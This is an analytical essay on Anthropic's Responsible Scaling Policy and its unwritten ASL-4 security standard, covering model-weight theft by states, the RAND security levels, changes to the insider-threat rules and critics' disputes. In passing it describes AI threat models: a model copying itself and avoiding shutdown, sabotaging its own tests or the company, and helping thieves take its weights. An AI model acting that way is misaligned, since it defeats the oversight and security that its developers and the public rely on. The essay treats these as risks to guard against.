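# Anthropic's unfinished ASL-4 security standard and its goal of protection against states

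## AI Safety Levels and the 2023 promise to define ASL-4 in advance

ASL-4 security is the level of protection against theft that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, planned for models much more dangerous than those it had in 2023. The name comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from AI first published in September 2023. Anthropic sorted its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter requirements than the one before. It described the first three levels in 2023 and promised to define the fourth by the time its models reached the third. In later versions of the policy, Anthropic said that ASL-4 security should stop states from stealing a model, but it published no list of requirements. In February 2026 it stopped defining future levels by lists of controls.

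### Why weight theft matters

A thief who wants an AI model needs its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains that weights need guarding because they condense the expensive computing power, data and algorithmic work that went into the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a copy costs very little by comparison, less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) on the estimate RAND used. The thief also needs the model's architecture, its structure before training, but RAND thought an attacker might infer that from the weights.

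A stolen copy also escapes the developer's safety measures. A company can monitor requests and cut off customers only while the model runs on servers it controls. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help much either, because a thief can fine-tune it, which means giving it a further, much shorter round of training. Anthropic (2023) wrote in version 1.0 of the RSP that safety training can "almost certainly be fine-tuned away" for under 1% of what the model cost to train. Anthropic therefore rated a model by its underlying knowledge and abilities, whether or not it would refuse to use them. The developer also cannot undo a leak. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

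### How an ASL ties security to capability

Anthropic modelled the ASLs loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which prescribe stricter handling for more dangerous pathogens. It limited the policy to catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. ASL-1 is for models that plainly pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and carries no requirements. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge, but that knowledge was too unreliable, or too close to what a search engine provides, to add much risk. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeds at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication.

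Anthropic wrote two groups of safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3. Deployment measures limit what people can do with a model in use. Containment measures address the danger of merely possessing a model, since someone might steal it or, at higher levels, it might escape by itself. Anthropic made containment a condition for training a model, not just for releasing it. This makes sense because a thief can take an unreleased model.

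To determine when stronger security was needed, Anthropic committed to testing models for next-level abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training compute that also counts improvements in method. The tests were meant to trigger early, with a sixfold margin in effective compute before the point of real concern, so that training could continue during evaluation. If a test triggered and the next level's containment measures weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyse the risk. If it found that a model had already passed the next threshold, it would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

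More broadly, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to comply with the safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state whose reckless scaling was about to cause a global catastrophe. In that case, it might loosen the restrictions substantially after consulting governments. Outside emergencies, the board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies.

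### Why Anthropic left ASL-4 open

Unlike biosafety levels, which classify existing pathogens, ASL-4 would have to classify models that nobody had built. Anthropic compared the whole exercise to "building the airplane while flying it" and expected that any safeguards it wrote for those models in 2023 would almost certainly not hold up over time.

Anthropic took an approach it called iterative commitments. It would define ASL-2 and ASL-3 immediately, define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and continue this way for ASL-5 and beyond. The company would then always have guardrails for its next model without having to guess what all the later ones would need.

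This is a reasonable answer to a real problem, but it depends heavily on the deadline and on the word "define". A company that misses the deadline will be writing its own rules when it already has a model waiting. An ASL consists of the abilities that place a model at that level and the safeguards that the level requires, and a company could define the abilities without defining the safeguards. Anthropic worded the promise in several inconsistent ways across version 1.0 and the accompanying announcement.

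| Where the wording appears | What Anthropic promised | Deadline | Does it cover security requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of iterative commitments | To define ASL-4 | By the time it reaches ASL-3 | Unclear |
| List of initial commitments | To define ASL-4 evaluations | Before first training ASL-3 models | No, only tests |
| Summary table of the levels | To define ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign evaluations | Before training ASL-3 models | No, only the threshold and tests |
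| ASL-3 containment measures | To develop a definition of ASL-4 capabilities, with protocols for warning-sign evaluations | Before first training ASL-3 models | No, only the threshold and tests |
| Procedure after a test triggers | To define the next level and implement its containment measures | Before resuming training of a model close to that level | Yes, but for ASL-4 only once a model comes close to it |
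| Anthropic's announcement | To write the ASL-4 measures | Before it reaches ASL-3 | Yes |

A warning-sign evaluation is a test that triggers somewhat below the level of real danger. Anthropic defined "before first training ASL-3 models" as before it continued training past the point where the ASL-3 tests triggered.

The most general wording, the promise to define ASL-4, could cover safety measures or only a capability threshold and tests. Anthropic explained in a footnote that "ASL-N" refers primarily to a set of safety measures, and only colloquially to a class of models, so defining ASL-4 would literally mean writing down its measures. In the sentence containing the promise, Anthropic also said it was defining ASL-2 and ASL-3 "now", and it wrote out containment and deployment measures for both. But one page later it restated the promise as the "ASL-4 iterative commitment" and mentioned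 only evaluations, and it repeated this narrower version twice more. A specific commitment usually settles the meaning of a general one, so the better reading of the policy's text alone is probably that Anthropic had to define a capability threshold and tests by the time it reached ASL-3, with the security requirements to follow later.

The announcement is hard to reconcile with that reading. In it, Anthropic said that it had not yet written its ASL-4 "measures" and had committed to writing them before reaching ASL-3. The same passage used "measures" for the security requirements and deployment safeguards of the lower levels, so the word can hardly mean tests. Anyone who read only the announcement would have expected a written security standard. The policy has the better claim to be the binding text, because the board had approved it and the announcement was a summary that referred readers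 to it for details. But Anthropic wrote both, and a company is responsible for how it describes its voluntary promises to the public.

Even a promise to define only the tests would have had some force, because version 1.0 required Anthropic to stop training a model that came close to ASL-4 until it had defined the level, updated the policy and put the containment measures in place. If the company does stop, writing the security standard late loses it time, but it doesn't train a more dangerous model without protection. If it is unwilling to stop for long, an early list of requirements becomes much more important, since without one it is unlikely to have the security ready when a model triggers the tests. Anthropic itself would also decide whether a triggered test had been overly conservative. If so, and if it confirmed that the model was not close to next-level risk, it could design new tests,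 update the policy and resume training.

### The 2023 guesses about ASL-4

Anthropic did not leave the subject entirely blank. Under the heading "Early Thoughts on ASL-4 and Higher", Anthropic guessed that a model would belong at ASL-4 if it had one or more of three abilities:

- Catastrophic misuse on a new scale. In at least one major field, for instance cyberattacks or bioweapons, AI models would be the main threat to national security and no longer just one contributor among several. A related criterion was that releasing the model without safeguards could cause millions of deaths.
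- Replication in the real world. The model could unambiguously copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely, although focused human effort could still stop it.
- Autonomous AI research. The weights would give a massive boost to a malicious AI development programme.

The last of these is the most directly relevant to theft, because the danger is that a rival developer could get the weights and use them to build further dangerous systems.

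Anthropic offered what it called a possible sketch of the ASL-4 safeguards. It wanted safety research to advance far enough to support an "affirmative case" that a model would not try to undermine its safeguards or cause a catastrophe by itself. Automated systems would check all use, inside and outside the company, for attempts to cause harm, steal weights or alter training runs, and an alarm would trigger a shutdown procedure. External auditors would verify the measures. Evaluators would have to account for the possibility that a model could sabotage its own tests.

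The ASL-4 sketch called for stronger security than the strongest technology companies had at the time. Theft should be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", even if they had help from a significant number of employees and from the model itself. Anthropic's examples of possible measures included the secure rooms in which US intelligence agencies handle classified material, software protection fit for Top Secret information, and confidential computing, which keeps data protected inside the processor while a program uses it. At ASL-3, Anthropic aimed only to make theft significantly expensive for states.

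None of this was a commitment, and Anthropic warned that the final version would probably bear little resemblance to its guesses. The guesses are also vague about how hard the attacking state is trying, which matters a great deal.

RAND supplied a scale for this the following year. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strength of the operation that each should withstand. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprinted the attacker profiles behind them:

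| Level | Operations it should stop | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access |
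| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with access to state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure and access built up over decades |

"State-level" therefore covers two different standards. The leading cyber nations can each run more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, while SL5 concerns the handful that the most capable states care about most, with budgets a hundred times larger. RAND is also less confident about SL5. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most of the operations in its class, but only that someone "could plausibly" claim the same of an SL5 system. RAND's benchmarks for SL4 include hardware limits on how fast data can leave the system and four independent layers of security. For SL5,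 they include eight layers and, except in production use, storage of the weights on a completely isolated network.

In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed sharply, with some believing the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker and others believing no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Engineers have since treated SL5 as a design target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first revision of a standard for AI data centres at that level, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* contains a proposed design for purpose-built facilities.

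On RAND's scale, Anthropic's 2023 sketch falls between SL4 and SL5, probably nearer SL5. RAND listed confidential computing under SL4 but put protection equivalent to Top Secret requirements under SL5. Making theft prohibitively costly for a state with a billion dollars to spend also belongs under SL5. But Anthropic wrote its sketch before RAND published its final report and offered the measures only as examples, so the comparison can't establish which level the company had in mind.

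Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to become relevant within a year or two, and it thought that sufficient security for ASL-4 would need new research and several years of advance planning. On those estimates, the company would have to start building ASL-4 security well before any test showed that it was needed, and would have no written standard to follow unless it wrote one early.

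## What versions 2.0 to 2.2 said ASL-4 security must do

In versions 2.0 to 2.2 of the policy, in effect from October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic described ASL-4 security in about three sentences. It named two model abilities that would require the standard and one class of attacker it should stop. Readers must infer any further detail from the attackers that Anthropic left out of ASL-3.

### Which models would need ASL-4 security

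In version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic stopped using ASLs to classify models and used the term only for sets of safeguards. Each set had a Deployment Standard against misuse by users and a Security Standard against theft. The policy separately listed Capability Thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protection, and the Required Safeguards for each.

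Version 2.0 had no thresholds for ASL-4. Anthropic wrote that it was still working on them and would add them later. The closest was a threshold for AI research and development (AI R&D), which a model would reach if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic or dramatically accelerate AI progress. Such a model needed at least ASL-3 security. Anthropic expected it to also need an unnamed "higher security standard" against theft by state-level adversaries, especially if it could dramatically accelerate progress. Anthropic postponed the details until its models could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

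Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gave the higher standard its name. In the same version, Anthropic split the AI R&D threshold in two and added a second threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It did not change any of the four thresholds in version 2.2.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Security Standard |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use CBRN weapons | ASL-3 |
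| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the CBRN programmes of moderately resourced states that already have expert teams | ASL-4 expected, with more information in "a future update" |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4, and perhaps something higher |

Beside AI R&D-5, Anthropic added in brackets that ASL-4 security "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". It gave no other definition and didn't say how determined a state the standard should withstand, which is the difference between SL4 and SL5 on RAND's scale. Since Anthropic thought AI R&D-5 might need stronger security than ASL-4, it probably didn't mean ASL-4 to stop everything a state could do. The AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) likewise assumed in a series of short posts,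 *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, that ASL-4 security would not withstand a high-effort attack by a state.

CBRN-4 covers help such as designing new weapons, speeding up existing processes or removing technical barriers. Under Anthropic's working definition, a model met the threshold if it could bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the abilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. That definition is a little odd for a threshold about state programmes, because a team of junior biologists could just as well work for a terrorist group.

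Anthropic defined AI R&D-5 by the growth of effective compute. It estimated that the effective compute of leading models had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, combining a factor of 4.2 from more computing power, 2.8 from better algorithms and, on an informal estimate, 3 from improvements made after the main training run (4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35). A model would reach the threshold if Anthropic observed or projected two years of such progress within a single year, roughly a 1,000-fold increase (35²). The increase had to appear in the world's most capable model, so the threshold measures how fast the whole field is moving, and nobody can test a model for that directly. By the time the acceleration is measurable, the model causing it may have been in use for months.

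Despite its number, AI R&D-4 did not require ASL-4 security. In version 2.0, Anthropic expected the whole combined threshold, including the automated junior researcher, to need protection against states. After splitting the threshold, it kept that expectation only for AI R&D-5. For AI R&D-4, it required ASL-3 security and a written case that it had identified the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels.

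Greenblatt thought that AI R&D-4 should probably have triggered ASL-4 security. He argued that ASL-3 has to be good enough for every model up to the point where ASL-4 takes over. He guessed that a model just past AI R&D-4 would speed up AI research by about 1.5 times, and that Anthropic might not require ASL-4 until the speed-up was something like five times. A state would have good reason to steal a model well before that. Greenblatt was responding to the changelog to version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), dated nine days earlier. In it, Anthropic had argued that theft was not the main danger at AI R&D-4, and that it was more concerned about AI systems sabotaging the company from within. That is a good reason to worry about sabotage, but it doesn't show that theft would be harmless. Anthropic's 2023 sketch had put a model at ASL-4 if its weights would be a massive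 boost to a malicious AI programme. A model that can do a junior researcher's work without tiring, and that anyone can copy, seems at least a step towards that.

Two other abilities from the 2023 sketch were no longer directly tied to ASL-4. Anthropic changed self-replication from a threshold to a checkpoint that would prompt further testing. It put cyberattacks under "ongoing assessment" because it didn't yet know what level of ability should count or what safeguards it should require. A state might steal a model mainly to use it for hacking, but under these versions no level of hacking ability would by itself have required ASL-4 security.

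From version 2.1 on, Anthropic promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before it trained or deployed a model that reached the threshold. It also wrote that it believed its Required Safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning. Nobody outside the company could assess that belief for ASL-4 security, because there was no list of safeguards.

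### What Anthropic specified for ASL-3 but not for ASL-4

The ASL-3 Security Standard shows what a written standard looked like in this period. Anthropic had to show that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and it had to meet four criteria:

- **Threat modelling.** Anthropic had to work out who might attack, what they would want and how they might get in, using established methods, and had to plan for revising the analysis.
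- **Security frameworks.** It had to follow industry standards and extend them where necessary. This included strict limits on access to weights, checks on the software and hardware used to build models, monitoring, and traps for intruders. Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its employees in security or closely related work.
- **Audits.** It had to plan audits of the security programme and report the findings to management. Anthropic expected these to include independent checks and attacks staged by well-known outside experts.
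- **Third-party environments.** It had to document how models would meet the same criteria on a partner's systems.

In October 2024 Anthropic also published a non-binding list of 17 kinds of security control that it planned for ASL-3. One would require employees to have a colleague's approval and a hardware key to get temporary access to weights. Others included decoy weights to catch intruders and regular sweeps of offices for listening devices.

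The policy included none of this for ASL-4. Its glossary defined the ASL-2 and ASL-3 Standards but not an ASL-4 Standard. It also had no emergency procedure for a model that needed ASL-4 security before that security was ready. For ASL-3, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would delete the weights, and it would not train models of equal or greater ability until ASL-3 security was in place.

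Anthropic's original reason for waiting was that nobody could yet predict the right safeguards. That reason became weaker in version 2.0, which rewrote ASL-3 to be "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" so that the company could change particular measures as it learned more. An ASL-4 standard that general would have required little prediction. Anthropic could have named the attackers, said how much confidence it wanted, adapted the same four criteria, and left the engineering for later.

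### Working out the rest from ASL-3

Anthropic named the attackers that ASL-3 security covered and excluded, so we can roughly infer which ones remained for ASL-4. ASL-3 covered politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic employees with some exceptions, and state programmes that attack many targets with common techniques. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks from previously unknown software flaws. Version 2.2 also excluded any insider compromised by a state and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

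Four attackers illustrate how the rules work:

| Attacker | ASL-3 in versions 2.0 and 2.1 | ASL-3 in version 2.2 | ASL-4, by inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ransomware gang | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A state's mass phishing campaign | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The same state attacking Anthropic through previously unknown flaws | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A recruited engineer with access to the weights | Mostly covered if criminals recruited the engineer, but not if a state did | Not covered | Probably covered |

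The gang counts as organised cybercrime unless it is one of the about ten groups with state-level resources. Whether the standard covers the state depends on its method. ASL-3 security should stop the state's hackers if they send the same fraudulent email to thousands of companies, but the standard doesn't cover them if they spend a year building an attack on Anthropic alone. The answer for the engineer changed in May 2025. Before then, it depended on who recruited the engineer. Afterwards, the engineer's access was enough to put the threat out of scope, even if the recruiter was an ordinary criminal.

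The inference that ASL-4 security had to protect against a group is safest for states, since Anthropic's one-line definition mentions them. It is fairly safe for the ten non-state groups, because Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it would consider measures against them at higher ASLs. It is less certain for insiders. In versions 2.0 and 2.1, Anthropic promised to strengthen its protection against them as part of its "ASL-4 preparations", but in version 2.2 it changed this to preparations for "higher security levels", which no longer tied insiders specifically to ASL-4.

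This method also produces only a list of attackers. The list doesn't specify how much money the attacking state has, how many engineers it may have recruited, or how likely Anthropic must be to stop it.

Anthropic excluded these attackers from ASL-3 because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that can only teach beginners, and CBRN-4 is roughly the point at which such a state would gain more. This reasoning is sensible, but it assumes that the thief keeps the model to itself. Greenblatt pointed out that someone might steal a model for other reasons, such as its commercial value, and that it could then spread widely. A state that didn't need the model's help with weapons could still put it within reach of people who did.

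### Two kinds of attacker that Anthropic moved out of ASL-3

In 2023 Anthropic had aimed for security under which states could not steal ASL-3 weights "without significant expense". It dropped this aim in version 2.0 and described the change as clarifying which attackers were in scope. The change was more than a clarification, since it reduced the protection ASL-3 aimed for against targeted state attacks from modest to none. The old aim was hard to enforce because Anthropic never said how much expense was significant, and a few million dollars means little to a large intelligence service. The new text at least made clear to outsiders exactly which attackers Anthropic did not claim to stop. But all protection against targeted state attacks now depended on ASL-4, which Anthropic hadn't written.

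The change on insiders drew more criticism, partly because of its timing. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 had a footnote that excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic replaced it with the much broader exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before announcing that it had activated ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents Claude Opus 4 as the first model released under those protections.

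Anthropic called this a minor revision and explained it by the harms it expected. At CBRN-3, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. The relatively few employees who might be able to steal a model did not change the risk much. At AI R&D-4, it worried mainly about sabotage by the AI itself.

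Greenblatt was somewhat sympathetic to the argument about CBRN-3, but he doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights, and he thought a large share of its technical staff might have access to one. He also noted that criminals often break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. If Anthropic no longer aimed to withstand employees with such access, it was hard to see how it could still be highly protected against organised cybercrime. This seems to me the more serious objection, because Anthropic still promised to stop those criminals.

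He also suspected that Anthropic's security met the new requirement but not the old one. If so, the company might have been breaking its own policy before it changed the text. He acknowledged that there could be innocent explanations. For example, Anthropic might have met the old rule with temporary measures that cost too much to keep. His larger complaint was that outsiders had no way to find out whether the company had broken its policy. He added that other AI companies had made weaker security commitments.

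Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, found another problem with the footnote. ASL-3 security was supposed to stop corporate espionage teams, but he wrote in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* that an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose data centres run Claude, could give such a team physical access to the machines. He put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. But he argued that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate spies without making an exception for its partners.

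Jason Clinton, who works on security at Anthropic, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, including the cloud. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said Habryka's scenario was out of scope because of the May 2025 change. He counted people with authorised access at partner companies as insiders, and he was mainly concerned about individuals and small terrorist groups, who would not have that kind of access. Habryka replied that nearly everyone he had asked understood "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He named Zach Stein-Perlman, another critic of AI companies' safety policies, as someone who agreed. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, while readers had imagined 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access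 to the weights. He said he had taken the exclusion to mean authorised access to the weights themselves, but that even after asking around he didn't know why the footnote referred to "systems that process model weights".

Karnofsky concluded that including such specific detail in the policy was probably a mistake, because it is hard to know in advance which measures will reduce risk the most. That concern is fair for technical controls, but this dispute arose because Anthropic had not clearly defined who counted as an "insider".

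## Whether Anthropic kept its promise when it reached ASL-3

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. By then it had published two thresholds for ASL-4 security but no requirements. This was consistent with the ASL-4 provisions of the policy in force that day. The company had withdrawn part of its 2023 promise 52 days earlier, and it had judged that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protection. Critics objected to the withdrawal, and much of the argument was about what Anthropic had originally promised.

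### How Anthropic reworded the promise

In version 2.0, in October 2024, Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Instead, it wrote that it would add Capability Thresholds for ASL-4 and test any model that passed an ASL-3 threshold against these "forthcoming" thresholds before deploying it. This effectively set a deadline for the thresholds, since Anthropic couldn't test a model against thresholds it hadn't written. The ASL-4 safeguards had no such deadline. The closest commitment was in the rules on AI R&D, where Anthropic promised to specify the safeguards in more detail once its models could do two-to-eight-hour software tasks.

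Anthropic did not mention the removal in the version 2.0 changelog. It said there that it would stop defining its tests in advance because predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. An attentive reader could have inferred that Anthropic had also dropped its promise of predefined ASL-4 tests.

In the changelog for version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, Anthropic finally said that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" by the time it developed ASL-N models. It would no longer have to define tests for ASL-4 before it built a model that needed ASL-3. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities don't naturally fall into discrete levels, so the old commitment would add needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded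 its safeguards.

This argument is reasonable for tests, since a model might reach CBRN-4 while still far from AI R&D-5, and then there would be no single point at which it became an "ASL-4 model". But the argument doesn't justify leaving the ASL-4 security standard unwritten, because Anthropic still treated that as one standard and named it beside both thresholds.

Anyone who relied on Anthropic's website would have missed the change, because the company described version 2.1 there as "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment without saying that it replaced an old one.

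In version 2.1, Anthropic also dropped its promise to specify safeguards when its models reached the two-to-eight-hour tasks, replacing it with the "as soon as feasible" deadline that applied to every threshold. It had partly kept the promise by splitting the AI R&D threshold and adding some detail about each half. Version 2.2 kept the deadline, along with a duty to add any thresholds for which a new set of safeguards would be insufficient. Moving to ASL-3 therefore required Anthropic to say which abilities ASL-3 could not handle, but not how it would handle them.

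Version 2.2 set a much later deadline for writing the ASL-4 standard. On the broadest reading of the 2023 promise, Anthropic had to write the standard a full level before needing it. Under version 2.2, it could wait until just before it needed the standard, although it had estimated in 2023 that the security itself would take several years to plan.

### The charge and Anthropic's replies

On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in Obsolete that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. His report, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), quoted the 2023 sentence about defining ASL-4, which he took to mean that Anthropic would not release an ASL-3 model until it had defined ASL-4. He pointed out that Anthropic's policy at the time contained no such definition.

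An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how ASLs worked. After he published, the company added that it did have capability thresholds for ASL-4. He updated the article but replied that the 2023 promise had also covered warning-sign evaluations, and that the current policy didn't include them.

At least one critic who had repeated the charge online withdrew it because of the thresholds, explaining that he remembered the original promise as being about thresholds, not safeguards. In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee listed CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 as the company's ASL-4 thresholds. AI R&D-4 actually required only ASL-3 security, but the employee's reply still works with AI R&D-5 in its place.

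Lovely's word "quietly" is only partly fair. He clarified after publication that a marked-up PDF on Anthropic's website discussed the change, and a reader pointed out that it was also in the changelog at the bottom of version 2.1. But Anthropic disclosed the change more than five months after the original wording had gone, and in a place where few people would look.

The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, have to propose a change, and the board has to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This makes it harder for one executive to delete an awkward commitment, but it is a weak check because the people who propose a change also run the company that the commitment restricts, and the Trust has no veto. Lovely added that the Trust seemed to be behind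 schedule. *TIME* had reported in 2024 that the Trust would appoint three of five directors by that November, but Anthropic's website still listed only four directors in total.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz later made a broader criticism in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thought Anthropic had not been proactive enough about ASL-4 and had changed its requirements somewhat when they became inconvenient.

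### Which versions of the promise Anthropic kept

The 2023 wordings give different answers, so it is worth checking each one against what Anthropic had published by 22 May 2025.

| What Anthropic promised in 2023 | What it had in May 2025 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| To define ASL-4 | Two thresholds and a one-line aim of stopping state-level theft | Only if "define" means setting thresholds |
| To define ASL-4 capabilities | CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 | Yes, though possibly late |
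| To define ASL-4 evaluations, including warning signs | An assessment of Opus 4, but no predefined tests in the policy | Probably not in the sense meant in 2023 |
| To write the ASL-4 measures | No list of measures | No |
| To define ASL-4 and implement its containment measures before resuming training of a model close to it | A finding that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 | The duty did not arise, if that finding was right |

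The thresholds may have been late because the 2023 deadline was tied to training, not release. Anthropic may well have already been training Opus 4 when it published the CBRN-4 threshold, less than two months before the model's release.

The wording about evaluations is the hardest to judge. Anthropic assessed Opus 4 against the higher thresholds, so it must have had some tests. But an assessment before release doesn't show that the company had defined its tests before training. Under the 2023 system the board approved tests in advance, and Anthropic dropped that in version 2.0.

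In October 2024, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* argued that the old policy had never fully specified any evaluations or suggested that Anthropic would design them before a training run. The point about detail is fair, and it makes the loss of the promise seem less serious. The point about timing is harder to accept for ASL-4, because Anthropic had explicitly tied defining the ASL-4 evaluations to training ASL-3 models.

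Anthropic could also argue that the promise was not yet due because it hadn't definitely reached ASL-3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* says Anthropic was still determining whether Opus 4 needed the standard and might return the model to ASL-2. This argument is weak because the 2023 deadlines depended on warning tests, and waiting for certainty defeats the purpose of an early warning. But Anthropic had since replaced those tests, so outsiders can't easily tell whether Opus 4 would have triggered them.

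Anthropic kept its promise to set thresholds, at least by the time of release, but didn't keep the promise, made in its announcement, to write the safeguards. It withdrew the promise about tests at roughly the time it was coming due. Anthropic must have known it would soon be due, because when it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet earlier in 2025, it warned that future models might soon need ASL-3.

Whether the withdrawal broke a promise depends on how binding one takes a voluntary policy to be. If the 2023 policy was Anthropic's best plan at the time, the company was free to improve it. But Anthropic used the word "commit", and a company that can cancel a commitment shortly before it falls due is barely bound by it, even if it follows the correct procedure.

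### How a rule-out kept the missing standard from applying

Anthropic could release Opus 4 without an ASL-4 standard because version 2.2 required the standard only for models that might have reached CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5. The procedure for deciding this had five steps:

1. Anthropic checks whether a model is notably more capable than the last one it tested fully. This means a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model.
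2. If so, it runs a comprehensive assessment. It has to identify the most likely routes to serious harm, test for the skills they require, and predict how much the results will improve before the next round. It runs the tests on versions without safety training.
3. If it can't show that the model is far enough below the thresholds for ASL-3, it acts as though the model had passed them and applies ASL-3 protections.
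4. It repeats the assessment for thresholds that ASL-3 protections would not be enough for.
5. If the model is far enough below those too, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve its release under ASL-3. They share the decision with the board and the Trust before going ahead.

Opus 4 did not get past step 3. It did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some tests that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, so it applied the standard as a precaution. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, improved more modestly and did not come near the ASL-3 thresholds. Anthropic then reported that it had determined that Opus 4 did not require ASL-4.

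Anthropic deserves credit for setting a strict burden of proof, under which uncertainty counts against the model. At step 3 the company could proceed without certainty because it had an ASL-3 standard and had spent months preparing to meet it. It had no such fallback at step 5. If it had failed to rule out CBRN-4, it would have had to treat Opus 4 as needing protections that it hadn't described, let alone built, and would presumably have had to delay the release.

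This gave Anthropic a strong commercial reason to find that Opus 4 was below the threshold, and its own executives made the final decision. That isn't evidence that they were wrong. The gap between CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 is large, so Opus 4 quite plausibly fell between them. But a written standard would have made it easier for Anthropic to admit doubt. Anthropic acknowledged that tests for dangerous abilities are inherently difficult and that a model's status takes longer to determine as it approaches a threshold.

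The deadline for describing safeguards had a related weakness. Anthropic had to describe them before training a model that reached the threshold, but it might not learn that the model had reached it until testing after training. To address this, the policy required Anthropic to leave a margin for further improvements in the months after testing, including any that a thief might make, although Anthropic conceded that these were very hard to estimate.

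Anthropic strengthened its security even though it had not finished the ASL-4 standard. In its activation announcement, it described more than 100 security controls, mainly aimed at sophisticated non-state attackers. One is also relevant to theft by states: Anthropic had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. This works because the weights are very large files. Copying a one-terabyte model at one megabyte a second, for example, would take more than 11 days, which gives defenders time to notice. Anthropic hoped eventually to make undetected theft very difficult even for an attacker who had already compromised much of its network. RAND lists hardware limits of this kind among its SL4 measures, though Anthropic called its own version preliminary.

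### From Opus 4 to Opus 4.6

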